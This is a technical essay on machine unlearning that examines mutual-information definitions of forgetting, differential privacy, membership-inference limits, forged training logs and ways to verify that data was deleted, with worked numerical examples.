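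Experiments also show that a representation can carry information about images the model wasn't trained on. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) removed a random half of CIFAR-10 and retrained a model on the other half. The new model had a test accuracy of 89.2% and an "unlearning accuracy" (normally the share of forgotten images that a model gets wrong) of 11.0%. With 89% of the forgotten images classified correctly, Fano's inequality implies that the model's representation carries at least 1.71 nats of information about them.

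This means that two aims in Almudévar and Ortega's paper conflict. They call retraining the gold standard and want their map to turn each representation into roughly what the retrained model would have computed. They also require I(Z′;X) to be zero on the forget set. But for random deletions from CIFAR-10, a representation that matched the retrained model's would carry well over a nat of information about the input.

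### When a whole class goes

The conflict is milder if the forget set is an entire class. Every forgotten image then has the same label, so H(Y) is zero on the forget set and the label-information bound allows the input information to be zero. The two aims are also compatible for outputs, since the retrained models in Almudévar and Ortega's experiments had accuracies of 0.0%, 1.1% and 0.0% on the removed classes of the three datasets.

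Features learned from nine classes evidently work well for a tenth. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) removed one class from MNIST (handwritten digits) and one from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and retrained. The retrained models never predicted the missing class. But when the researchers refitted only the last layer, using all ten classes, accuracy on the missing class rose to 95.3% on MNIST and 91.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 97.5% and 93.6% for the original models in the same test.

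*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that most earlier work overlooked how a model retrained without a class classifies samples from that class. The paper used this behavior to build a stronger membership attack, which revealed weaknesses in existing unlearning methods. For example, if a model retrained without trucks usually classifies them as cars, an unlearned model that spreads its guesses evenly over the nine remaining classes is easy to distinguish from it.

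### Zero as a stricter aim

Supporters of the zero target can reasonably reply that they want more than retraining offers. Cohen and colleagues showed that retraining can expose other people's records. The before-and-after attacks that *CRFU* addresses can succeed even if the deletion worked. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to be unable to process their face is also asking for more than retraining, because a retrained system may still process it well.

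The stricter aim lowers accuracy on the forgotten images. If Z is independent of these images and they come from ten equally common classes, no classifier that takes Z as its input can label more than 10% of them correctly. The retrained model labeled 89% of them correctly.

Such a large drop also makes the forgotten images easy to recognise. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to get a forgotten image or a new one, and the model labels 10% of forgotten images and 89% of new ones correctly. An attacker who guesses "forgotten" whenever the model is wrong and "new" whenever it is right will be correct 89.5% of the time. With the retrained model, whose accuracy is nearly the same on both kinds of image, this method does little better than chance. To hide the difference, the developer would have to make the model fail on new images too. A zero target therefore protects the content of a forgotten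 image from someone who sees only Z, but anyone who has the image may be able to tell that it was on the deletion list.

The label-information bound differs from a similar quantity that Harutyunyan and colleagues studied in 2020, the information that trained weights contain about the training labels once the training inputs are known. Their quantity is defined over random training sets and training runs. It is zero if the images completely determine their labels, because the inputs leave nothing more to learn about them, but I(Z;Y) can be ln 10 in the same situation. If the labels are random, a network can fit them only by storing them, and the information in its weights grows with the number of labels it has memorised. Their quantity therefore measures what the weights retain from training, whereas the label-information bound applies equally to images the model has never seen.

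### The same weights with and without the record

Weight information depends on training by definition. But a user, regulator or court usually has only one finished model, and its weights may not show whether it was trained on a particular record.

Suppose a model consists of a single number w and learns from the records 1, 2 and 3. The loss for a record x is ½(w − x)², with gradient w − x. The average gradient is w − 2 over both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3}, so from the same starting point, training with or without the record 2 gives the same w at every step and ends at 2. Any function of the finished model therefore gives the same result in both cases, including input information, source information and the distance to a retrained model. Xu and Strohmer's audit can't distinguish the two training histories either.

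In this example, retraining does give the same model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe how a dishonest developer could deliberately create a similar match. Neural networks usually learn from minibatches, small groups of records whose gradients the software averages at each step. A developer can log the minibatches and the weights after each step, and an auditor can repeat the steps to check the log. To fake a deletion, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and replaces every minibatch in the log that contained the record with another that gives almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

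Averaging makes forging possible. If single-record updates have total variance σ², the average update from a random minibatch of b records differs from the mean update by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Nearly all large minibatches therefore give almost the same update. In a test with a small network for handwritten digits, the mismatch per step fell to about one part in a million with minibatches of 1,000. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) points out that a forged log can also be used to deny that a record was ever in the training data.

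Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that definitions based on weights are wrong. Their argument proves that nobody can read a model's history from its weights alone, but it is weaker as an objection to definitions that compare distributions. Suppose the owner of the 3 asks for deletion. Retraining on {1, 2} gives 1.5, but a developer who wants to keep the old model could produce a training log in which every random minibatch happened to contain only the 2. The log would be valid, because their definition doesn't restrict how the developer picks the data. Yet a sampling rule fixed in advance, such as drawing both records equally often, would almost never produce that log, so keeping the old model would not match the distribution of retrained models. Thudi and colleagues answer that a developer can adjust the sampling until the distributions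 do match. An auditor would then need evidence of how the developer chose the minibatches, which the weights can't provide.

### How hard is forging?

Later work suggests that an auditor who has the log can usually detect a forgery. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the mismatch from forged steps with the small differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a calculation. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, honest differences were at most about 10⁻⁶. When the forger had to replace every record in a minibatch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference.

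Deletion requests often concern a single record, and the evidence is less reassuring in that case. The forger can keep the rest of the minibatch, so the mismatch ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest difference. With a less precise number format and minibatches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest difference. The forger must still replace the record in every pass through the data. A good replacement is hard to find early in training, when the model's loss on the record is still high and the record's gradient is large.

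The auditor also has to decide how much mismatch to accept. Baluta and colleagues argue that the auditor should accept none, because the same software, hardware and random seed should reproduce a calculation exactly. They proved that existing attacks can't produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that, with the right settings, a calculation can be repeated exactly on the same hardware, but their results differed by about 10⁻⁶ on another type of graphics processor. An auditor who uses different hardware and tolerates less mismatch than that would reject an honest developer.

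Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how many possible records could replace a deleted one. In the single-number model, a replacement for the 2 has a gradient within ε of the original only if it lies within ε of 2, so suitable replacements lie in an interval of length 2ε. They prove that the volume of suitable replacements also shrinks in proportion to ε for linear regression and one-layer networks, and often much faster in high dimensions. A random draw from ordinary data is therefore very unlikely to be a suitable replacement. A forger would need unusual records, which a statistical test on the claimed training data could reveal. The argument is weaker for datasets with many near-duplicates, where a suitable replacement may already be present.

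All these replies assume that the auditor has a training log. They don't contradict Thudi and colleagues' basic point about the finished model.

### Checking the deletion

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a provider that controls the whole training process and can alter logs or adjust the final model to pass a test. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues sort verification methods into two types and show that a provider can get past both while keeping the information it claims to have removed.

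Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, first show that a provider can fake unlearning without changing any internal representation, and that such fakes pass output-based tests about 97% of the time. Their alternative test requires both the original and the unlearned model. For each forgotten record, it measures how four things change between the two models: which units are active, the direction of the representation, its nearest neighbours, and its closeness to other records of the same class. It makes the same measurements on matched retained records, so that a general drift of the model doesn't count as forgetting. It also shuffles the labels marking which records are forgotten, to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. The model passes only if at least two of the four measures show a clear effect.

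This verifier was correct for 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of individual record deletions, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It is a more demanding test than a score on outputs, but it detects a change specific to the forget set. If the owner of the 2 in {1, 2, 3} asks for deletion, honest retraining changes nothing, so the developer would fail the test. The test also depends on the software that extracts the representations being trustworthy.

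A different approach is to prove that the developer ran the right procedure. Earlier schemes used secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that these schemes don't prevent forging. A developer could pick minibatches that imitate the deleted record and still correctly prove that training used them.

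In *zkUnlearner*, the developer commits to the dataset at the start and can't change it later. A hidden list of bits marks each record as kept or deleted. The developer retrains with the deleted records multiplied by zero and proves that every gradient step followed this rule. Later lists can delete more records but can't restore any. Verifiable random numbers, not the developer, determine the minibatches. With 256 records and minibatches of ten, each pass has 26 minibatches. If the developer could choose freely, about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible minibatches would leave out a given record.

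Zhao and colleagues note that these proofs concern the computation and do not cover the rounding errors it accumulated. They regard such proofs as complementary to their own certificate for the released weights.

### Use and influence

A record can be used in training without changing the result, just as removing 2 from {1, 2, 3} leaves the mean unchanged. A model can also contain a record's information without having been trained on that record. If two people contribute the same photograph and one withdraws, a model retrained without the withdrawn copy still learns the same things from the other. Wang and colleagues' system can flag retained records whose gradients closely resemble a deleted record's. They hesitate to delete such records automatically, because this could infringe other people's rights and let malicious users damage the model through deletion requests.

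A deleted record can also influence a model through its initial weights. Suliman and colleagues note that a training log is valid evidence about the data only if the initial weights are random. If "retraining" starts from the old model, the deleted record may have shaped those weights even though it appears in none of the new minibatches.

A proof of procedure is therefore the right evidence for the claim that a record was not used. The claim that it left no influence requires a comparison with models trained without it, and a controlled experiment can show which quantities are suitable for that comparison. Before each training run, toss a coin C to decide whether to include the record, and keep everything else the same. Afterwards, compute the proposed score from the weights W and see whether it predicts the coin. By the data-processing inequality,

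I(score;C) ≤ I(W;C).

With {1, 2} as the other data and 3 as the record, the model ends at 2 if the record is included and 1.5 if it isn't, so W determines how the coin fell and the right-hand side is ln 2. With {1, 3} as the other data and 2 as the record, the right-hand side is zero, and no score can do better than guessing. Input information fails this test even when W determines how the coin fell, because for an encoder that gives every image a different code, it is ln n whichever way the coin falls.

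For neural networks, the practical version is to retrain several times and compare scores. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the distribution of retrained models as its reference for correct forgetting, and *Forgetting by Rewriting* reports the range over five retrained models. The first row of the table below gives accuracy on the missing class after refitting the last layer. The second gives accuracy after a linear map converts the features to the original model's features. The third measures how well a linear formula predicts from the features whether an image belongs to the missing class, where 1 is perfect.

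| | MNIST, original | MNIST, retrained | Fashion-MNIST, original | Fashion-MNIST, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted last layer | 0.975 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.936 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Map to original features | 0.971 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.877 | 0.27–0.56 |
| Linear prediction of the forget label | 0.837 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.734 | 0.61–0.64 |

The map to the original features responds strongly to whether the model trained on the class, separating the two kinds of model by a wide margin. Refitting the last layer barely separates them. The third row, a rough linear counterpart of source information, also changes with training, but a score of zero would be far outside the retrained range on both datasets. These results favour source information over input information as a sign of training on a class, provided that the target is the retrained range. They don't show whether the same holds for scattered records,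 for which Jeon and colleagues abandoned the source label. The experiment also can't establish the history of one particular model, because the coin was flipped only once for that model.

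## What an average over data says about one particular sample

A deletion request usually concerns one record or a few, but mutual information is an average over inputs, training runs or both. If 1,000 non-negative terms average 0.01 nats, one of them can be as large as 10 nats. A limit on the average can therefore hold even if the representation retains a lot of information about the record someone asked to delete.

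### A forget set of one record

Suppose the forget set is a single photograph. X then has only one possible value, so there is no uncertainty about which photograph produced Z. H(X) is therefore zero, and so is I(Z;X), which can't exceed H(X). Every model meets Almudévar and Ortega's condition, even one that has memorised the photograph and that the developer has done nothing to change.

I(Z;X) is zero for a single record, at most ln 2 for two records, and at most ln 5000, or 8.52 nats, for 5,000 records, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. The same unchanged model can therefore score zero when one person asks for a record to be deleted and several nats when others join the request.

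Unlearning methods still affect a single record because they minimise a variational upper bound on the mutual information, not the mutual information itself. With only one record x, the marginal p(z) equals p(z|x), so the mutual information is zero and the bound reduces to KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)). When r is a standard Gaussian, minimising this term pushes the record's representation towards noise, which may well make the record harder to recognise. But the data-processing inequality can't explain that improvement, because the mutual information was already zero before training.

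If X ranges over a larger population that includes the photograph, I(Z;X) is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over that population, and the photograph has its own term. But that term has little effect on the average. Suppose an encoder gives each of 5,000 equally likely images a different code. If the developer replaces one image's code with a random choice from the others, drawn anew each time the image is encoded, I(Z;X) falls by only about 0.002 nats.

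### Diluting the record

Source information doesn't have this problem, because even a single forgotten record can be compared with retained ones. In Xu and Strohmer's game, though, forgotten data make up only a share α of one side, the mixture. Let P be the distribution of outputs for retained inputs and Q the distribution for forgotten ones. I(G;B′), the information that an output gives about which side it came from, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sides, meaning their average KL divergence from the midpoint between them. The JSD is convex and never exceeds ln 2, so

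I(G;B′) = JSD((1 − α)P + αQ, P) ≤ (1 − α) JSD(P,P) + α JSD(Q,P) ≤ α ln 2.

For one record in 50,000, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about twice the true maximum for small α. A language model that reproduces the record word for word would pass the relaxed test at any realistic threshold μ.

*Forgetting-MarI* converts mutual information into a limit on the observer's accuracy, and for 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats the limit is 50.3%. Even this low limit is weak evidence that the forgotten record is protected, because the observer sees that record only once in 100,000 draws.

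The dilution also appears in the paper's own guarantee for language models. In one of its examples, a model must forget a *New York Times* article but keep the facts that an authorised *Washington Post* article also reports. The guarantee compares two scores for the forgotten text: its average log-probability per token when the model reads the text's own preceding words, and the same average when the model reads a retained text instead. If φ is the forget share and the model gives every true token a probability of at least γ in both cases, the difference is at most

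2√2 · √I / (γφ),

where I is the mutual information that training penalises. Take γ = 0.1. Both probabilities then lie between 0.1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3, whatever the model does. For one text in 50,000, the theorem improves on 2.3 only if I is below about 3 × 10⁻¹² nats.

A developer can undo the dilution by showing the forgotten text more often. If each batch contains equal amounts of forgotten and retained text, φ is 1/2, and any I below 0.0017 nats improves on 2.3. But driving the difference to zero is then a questionable goal, because an article's own opening normally predicts its next words better than another article's opening does, even for a model that has seen neither article.

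### Comparing the record directly

At the extreme, the developer could drop the mixture and compare the record alone with the retained data. If the model is deterministic and its outputs are real numbers that vary continuously across inputs, no retained input produces exactly the same output as the forgotten record. The source information is then ln 2, and every such model fails, including the retrained one.

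A model that reproduces the record and gives that output for no other input fails marginal unlearning's worst-case definition, because the odds for that output are infinite no matter how small α is. But the retrained model also fails, because its real-valued output for the record is unique too.

If the model returns only class labels, nearly every model passes. Suppose it labels the forgotten image "cat" and gives the same label to 10% of retained images. The label is then ten times as likely for the forgotten image as for a retained one, but with α = 1/50,000 it is only 1 + 9/50,000 = 1.00018 times as likely under the mixture as among retained images. The model passes for any ε above 0.00018, whether or not it trained on the image. For a single record, the original and retrained models therefore tend to either both pass or both fail.

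Xu and Strohmer reply that they forget a distribution, not a point, and they treat a requested record as one place where the distribution of forgotten data has non-zero density. This removes the infinite odds, because no single output then has a positive probability. But somebody has to choose the distribution, and whether the model passes depends on that choice. Suppose the retained data are numbers spread evenly from −3 to 3, and the model returns its input. If we replace the forgotten number with an even spread of width w around it, forgotten outputs are 6/w times as dense as retained ones. With α = 1/50,000 and ε = 1, the definition allows a ratio of about 86,000, so the model passes if w is at least 0.00007 and fails if w is smaller, even though it learned nothing from the record in either case.

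An early version of Xu and Strohmer's paper stated the definition for one record. That definition compares N random draws from the retained data with N − 1 such draws plus the forgotten record. If an observer sees one randomly chosen output, it comes from the forgotten record with probability only 1/N, so the record's effect is diluted again. If the observer sees all N outputs, there is no dilution, but a distinctive output reveals the record's presence even in a model retrained without it.

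### How a small average can hide a full exposure

Weight information avoids these problems because it concerns what training left in the weights, but here too an average can hide an exposure. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute a yes/no answer, and the trained weights reveal one person's answer exactly and nothing about anyone else's. The average leak is ln 2 divided by 1,000, or about 0.0007 nats per person. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who guesses the answer of a randomly chosen person is right at most 51.9% of the time. The actual figure is 50.05%, which is within the bound even though the attacker is always right about the exposed person.

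Chance in training can have the same effect. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) describes a mechanism that publishes a record with probability δ and otherwise publishes a blank. If the record has N equally likely values, the mutual information between the record and the output is δ ln N. With a million values and δ = 1/1,000, that is about 0.014 nats. A training procedure that stored a record in full in one run out of 1,000 would have equally low mutual information between the record and the weights, but the deployed model could have come from that run.

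Rare values also lower the average. If one person in 1,000 has a disease and a model reveals exactly who has it, the mutual information for each person is only 0.0079 nats, because almost everyone's result was easy to guess beforehand. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) gives a general counterexample in which mutual information approaches zero while the differential privacy parameter ε grows without limit. The counterexample fails for capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. In the disease example, the capacity is ln 2 nats, reached when half the population is ill.

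### Taking the worst case

Cuff and Yu use this idea to write differential privacy as a limit on mutual information. They consider queries to a database, but training can take the place of the query and the weights W the place of the answer. With R₁, …, Rₙ as the training records and R₋ᵢ as all of them except Rᵢ, the condition is

I(Rᵢ; W | R₋ᵢ) ≤ ε

for every record i and every possible distribution of the records. Since the limit applies to each i, the exposed person among the 1,000 counts for ln 2 nats instead of 0.0007. Since it applies to every distribution, rare values can't lower the score. The conditioning on R₋ᵢ covers an attacker who already knows all the other records.

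To see what the condition implies for an attacker, take two datasets that differ in one record, and let P and Q be the distributions of W that they produce. If the two datasets are equally likely, the mutual information is the average KL divergence of P and Q from their midpoint. The total variation between P and the midpoint is half the total variation between P and Q. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each half and averaging gives

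TV(P,Q) ≤ √(2ε).

With ε = 0.01 nats, the total variation is at most 0.14, so the attacker is right at most 57% of the time. The simple formula gives no useful limit once ε reaches 0.5 nats. Cuff and Yu also give an exact version, which works up to ln 2 nats and, at 0.5 nats, limits the attacker to being right about 95% of the time.

The condition provably lies between two standard forms of differential privacy. Strict ε-differential privacy implies the condition, with a limit of ε or ε², whichever is smaller, and the condition implies the looser (ε, δ) form. It is weaker than the strict form because it still averages over the randomness of training. For example, the mechanism that publishes a record with probability δ satisfies the condition with a limit of δ ln N, but fails the strict form for every ε.

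The looser form implies the mutual-information condition only if the records or the outputs have finitely many possible values, and the limit on mutual information grows with the logarithm of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 bytes, so the logarithm of the number of possible images is about 17,000 nats. If changing a single image can't alter the probability of any outcome by more than δ = 1/100,000, the tightest limit that Cuff and Yu's formula gives is 0.34 nats. Mutual information can therefore also overstate a danger when nearly all of it comes from a very rare event.

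Even the worst-case condition does not cover what other people's records reveal about a person. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database of yes/no entries that are all equal. Suppose it has 1,000 entries and the curator publishes their mean with enough random noise for strict differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The noise is typically about 0.01, while the mean is either 0 or 1, so the published number reveals everyone's answer. Yet the conditional information is zero, because an attacker who knows 999 of the answers already knows the last one. This limit is arguably right for a deletion request, since a model retrained without the record would still learn the answer from the other 999.

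If a person asks for two records to be deleted, limiting the information about each one separately isn't enough. In another of Cuff and Yu's examples, a mechanism holds two numbers and publishes a blank 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it publishes the number if the two are equal and the word "different" if they aren't. Someone who already knows one number can learn only whether the other matches it, which is at most 0.007 nats of information. But someone who knows neither can see the number itself when the two are equal. If a user uploaded the same real-valued record twice, the information about the pair is infinite. Strict differential privacy handles such cases better because its limit for k records is k times the limit for one.

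### A separate limit for each record

Differential privacy protects every record that anyone might have contributed, so the noise must be enough for the most unusual record, which is more than most records need. Cuff and Yu note that the condition can instead use a different limit εᵢ for each person. They also consider a stronger version, which limits the KL divergence between the distributions of W for any two datasets that differ in one record.

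For unlearning, a developer can compute that divergence for the actual dataset and the record to be forgotten. In the noisy-mean example, the divergence was 0.02 nats for one person and 2 nats for another whose number was more extreme. An average would overstate the first person's exposure and understate the second's, and reporting a figure for each person avoids both errors.

In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues study noisy gradient descent and replace the worst-case privacy loss with a separate loss for each record. Each loss bounds the Rényi divergence between the model and one retrained without that record. (Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL, and some members give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than the other.) The change improves the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness,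 because a record with little influence needs less unlearning.

### From weight information to membership attacks

*Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) derives the highest accuracy any membership attack could reach. In the simplest case, a fair coin decides whether the attacker sees a random training record or a new one from the same population. The attacker also has the weights, the training algorithm and the population's distribution, but not the other training records. The highest possible accuracy is exactly (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between two joint distributions, one of the weights with a training record and the other of the weights with a new record.

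A new record is independent of the weights, so the KL divergence between these two joint distributions is I(W;R). Pinsker's inequality then gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ √(I(W;R)/2).

This is a proved link between weight information and membership attacks, but Aubinais and colleagues warn that the bound is typically loose. How loose it is varies widely. For example, let W be the mean of 100 independent numbers from the same normal distribution, with no added noise. The correlation between W and any one number is 0.1, so the weight information is −½ ln(1 − 0.1²), or 0.0050 nats. The bound limits a membership attack to 52.5% accuracy, and the best attack achieves about 51.6%.

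Now let W store one of a million equally likely records with probability 1/1,000 and stay blank otherwise. The bound allows an attack success rate of up to 54.2%, but the best attack succeeds only 50.05% of the time, so the bound overstates the attacker's advantage over guessing by a factor of 83. If the record is instead a real number, I(W;R) is infinite and the bound is useless, although the best attack's success rate is still 50.05%.

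The limit also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Anyone who has the other 99 numbers can calculate the last one exactly from the mean. Cuff and Yu's condition covers this attacker, while the bound based on I(W;R) does not.

TV and I(W;R) are also averages over records. Aubinais and colleagues show that TV splits into one term for each possible record r. Each term is the total variation between the usual distribution of W and its distribution when r is in the training set. For the mean of 100 numbers, a number at the centre of the distribution has a term close to zero, and an attacker can correctly guess whether it was included only about 50.1% of the time. For a number three standard deviations from the centre, the figure is 56%. A person who asks for a record to be forgotten cares about the term for that record.

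Averages protect people best when many of them share the same data. Suppose records can take 100 equally common values, and a model with 10,000 training records publishes the exact count of each value. No model could reveal more about who is in the data, yet membership attacks can be at most 52.5% accurate according to Aubinais and colleagues' formula. But a linear regression with more dimensions than training records can fit every record perfectly, so an attacker only has to check whether the error on a record is zero.

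None of these limits applies to a single finished model with a known training set. Aubinais and colleagues point out that the best attack on such a model is always right, because the possible attacks include one that already contains the list of training records. A limit on membership attacks therefore has to describe the training procedure, as weight information does, even when the limit is specific to one record.

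### Testing one record against retrained models

A developer who can retrain many times can estimate what the procedure does to a particular record. Many membership attacks similarly compare the target model with "shadow models", which have the same architecture but were trained on other data from the same population. For unlearning, the natural comparison is between the record's loss in the unlearned model and its loss in many models retrained without that record.

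Georgiev, Park and colleagues call a record's expected loss in a perfectly retrained model its target value. Unlearning should raise the loss to this value and no further. They find that no single stopping point works well for all records, because records reach their targets at different times. An average over the forget set can hide this. If two records have target losses of 0.2 and 1.8, a model with a loss of 1.0 on both matches the average target exactly but is off by 0.8 on each record.

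The number of retrained models limits what the test can establish. If the record's loss is lower in the unlearned model than in all of 100 retrained models, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of retrained models would have a loss that low. That is good evidence that a single record, chosen in advance, still influences the model. But a developer who tests 1,000 records and flags the most extreme 1% should expect about ten false alarms even if unlearning was perfect. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Aubinais and colleagues note, other attacks may succeed even if one fails.

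## Whether the bounds can be computed tightly enough to certify anything

To certify that Z contains little information about the forgotten records, a developer needs a proved upper bound on the mutual information. Many standard tools give a lower bound instead. One example is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict labels from Z. By the label-information bound, an accurate probe proves that Z still contains information about the input. A probe that does no better than chance proves only that Z contains at least zero nats, which is true of every representation.

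InfoNCE, the objective behind Jeon and colleagues' index, is also a lower bound. MINE (mutual information neural estimation), another popular estimator, starts from a lower bound, but Poole and colleagues point out that its value on a finite sample is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The bottleneck methods' KL limit is an upper bound, which certification requires, but a developer can calculate it only if they know what noise the encoder adds.

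### Encoders without noise

Most networks add no noise when they make predictions. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the encoder returns z = x/1000. Recovering the first k decimal digits of x from z gives k ln 10 nats of information about x. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the mutual information between x and z is infinite, however much the encoder shrinks its input.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(Z;X) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, as tanh is. ReLU is a partial exception because it returns zero for all negative inputs, so it can give different inputs the same code. On a finite list of inputs, I(Z;X) is usually the logarithm of the list's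 length, as it was for the untrained encoder, and it changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing a code. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it.

An estimate of mutual information can fall even when the true value stays the same. Earlier researchers had reported that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and then lose some of it. They estimated the information by sorting each unit's activation into 30 bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs. They saw the later decline with tanh units, whose outputs pile up near −1 and 1, but not with ReLU units. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the true value for the tanh network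 is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. The binned estimates had tracked how tightly the network's representations clustered. If an estimate for a noiseless encoder falls after unlearning, the drop could also reflect tighter clustering rather than lost information.

Assuming some noise in the calculation makes the value finite, but Saxe and colleagues call such noise somewhat arbitrary because it plays no part in the network's operation. A developer could also exploit it. Suppose each coordinate of Z has variance 1 and the analysis assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each coordinate then carries at most ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, of information. If the developer divides every coordinate by 100 and multiplies the next layer's weights by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the maximum drops to 0.00005 nats. If the network actually added the noise, the next layer would amplify it too,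 and the predictions would get worse.

The data-processing inequality covers only what a system computes from the noisy version. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) points out that, for trained models, a limit on the information in a noisy copy of a model does not apply to a release computed from the noiseless model.

Almudévar and Ortega assume Gaussian noise because the KL divergence would otherwise be undefined, but their training algorithm never samples it. When they forget 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, the mutual information between those images and the noiseless output is therefore at its maximum, 8.52 nats, unless two of the images produce exactly the same output.

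### The floor of the forgetting loss

Suppose the developer did add the noise. The forgetting loss would then be a valid upper limit, but a very loose one. It is half the average squared distance between f(z) and the original representations of the training data. Let m be the mean of those representations and V their total variance, summed over coordinates. The average squared distance from any point c to the representations is V + ‖c − m‖², so

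forgetting loss = ½V + ½ E‖f(z) − m‖² ≥ ½V,

where E is the average over forgotten records. If the map sends every forgotten record to m, the output is pure noise and the true mutual information is zero, yet the loss is still ½V. With 512 coordinates of variance 1, that is 256 nats, 30 times as much as any representation could reveal about which of 5,000 records produced it. For the loss to fall below 8.52 nats even in this ideal case, the average variance per coordinate would have to be below 0.034.

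The floor comes from the convexity step that Almudévar and Ortega use to handle a mixture of Gaussians. It does no harm in training, since subtracting a constant from a loss doesn't change which map minimises it. It is also easy to remove. If r is instead a single Gaussian centred on m, the upper limit becomes

½ E‖f(z) − m‖²,

which is the forgetting loss minus its floor. This limit is zero when every forgotten record goes to m. The looseness of the published bound is therefore a repairable fault, and the missing noise is the more serious one.

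### Estimating information from samples

An auditor can't, in general, find an upper limit on mutual information just by collecting pairs of inputs and codes. Suppose one encoder ignores its input and returns a fresh random number, so its code reveals nothing about the input. Another looks the input up in a fixed table of random numbers, so its code identifies the input completely. If the auditor sees each input only once, the two encoders produce data that look the same. Any method that reliably gives a high enough limit for the second encoder must therefore give the same limit for the first, where it is too high to be useful. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know where the randomness comes from or encode the same inputs repeatedly.

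Lower bounds on mutual information tend to be loose when the true value is large. In InfoNCE, the average in the denominator includes the true pair, so with K pairs in a batch the ratio can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed ln K. A batch of 256 therefore limits the estimate to 5.55 nats, even when the true value is 8.52.

No cleverer estimator removes the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method returns at most

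2 ln N + 5

with at least 96% probability. For 50,000 samples this is 26.6 nats. To demonstrate 256 nats, an auditor would need more than 10⁵⁴ samples.

The argument is simplest for a KL divergence. Suppose a method knows P and tries to bound KL(P‖Q) from N samples of Q. A blend that draws from P with probability 1/N and otherwise from Q gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence from P to the blend is at most ln N. But N draws from the blend have at least a one-in-four chance of containing none from P, in which case they look just like draws from Q. A method that is reliable for the blend therefore can't report a bound above ln N for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

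The true value is at most 8.52 nats for a forget set of 5,000 records, so this theorem is a smaller obstacle than InfoNCE's batch size. Neither matters much for source information, which can't exceed ln 2 nats. The remaining problem is the critic, the trained part of InfoNCE that scores how well a code and a label go together. The estimate approaches the true value only if the critic is close to ideal. Suppose Z is two random bits and an input comes from the forget set exactly when the bits differ. Z then contains ln 2 nats about the source, but a critic that is linear in the bits can't detect any of it, because neither bit alone is related to the source. A more flexible critic would detect this pattern but might miss a subtler one. If a developer trains a model until a particular critic fails, the model may keep the information but encode it in a form that critic can't use.

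Upper bounds on source information tend to include other information as well. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) limits what a representation reveals about a sensitive attribute S, which plays the same mathematical role as the source label. The paper examines an upper bound on I(Z;S) that also includes I(Z;X|S), the information about the input that remains once S is known, which a useful representation needs. It reports that the bound still works well in its fairness experiments. In unlearning, such a bound would be at least 1.99 nats for a ten-class classifier with 95% accuracy, which exceeds the source label's maximum of 0.69 nats.

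### A certificate from a noisy channel

Most of these difficulties disappear if the encoder actually adds Gaussian noise of a known size. Poole and colleagues show that a developer who knows p(z|x) can compute lower and upper bounds on the mutual information. Both bounds compare the density of a code given its own input with its average density over a batch of inputs. That average includes the code's own input in the lower bound but not in the upper bound.

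For a forget set the calculation is even simpler, because X has 5,000 known values and p(z) is therefore the average of 5,000 known Gaussians. The developer can draw a million codes and average ln(p(z|x)/p(z)) to estimate the mutual information with a standard error below 0.01 nats. Source information takes more computation, but the same method works if the developer averages the Gaussians over the forget set and the retain set separately.

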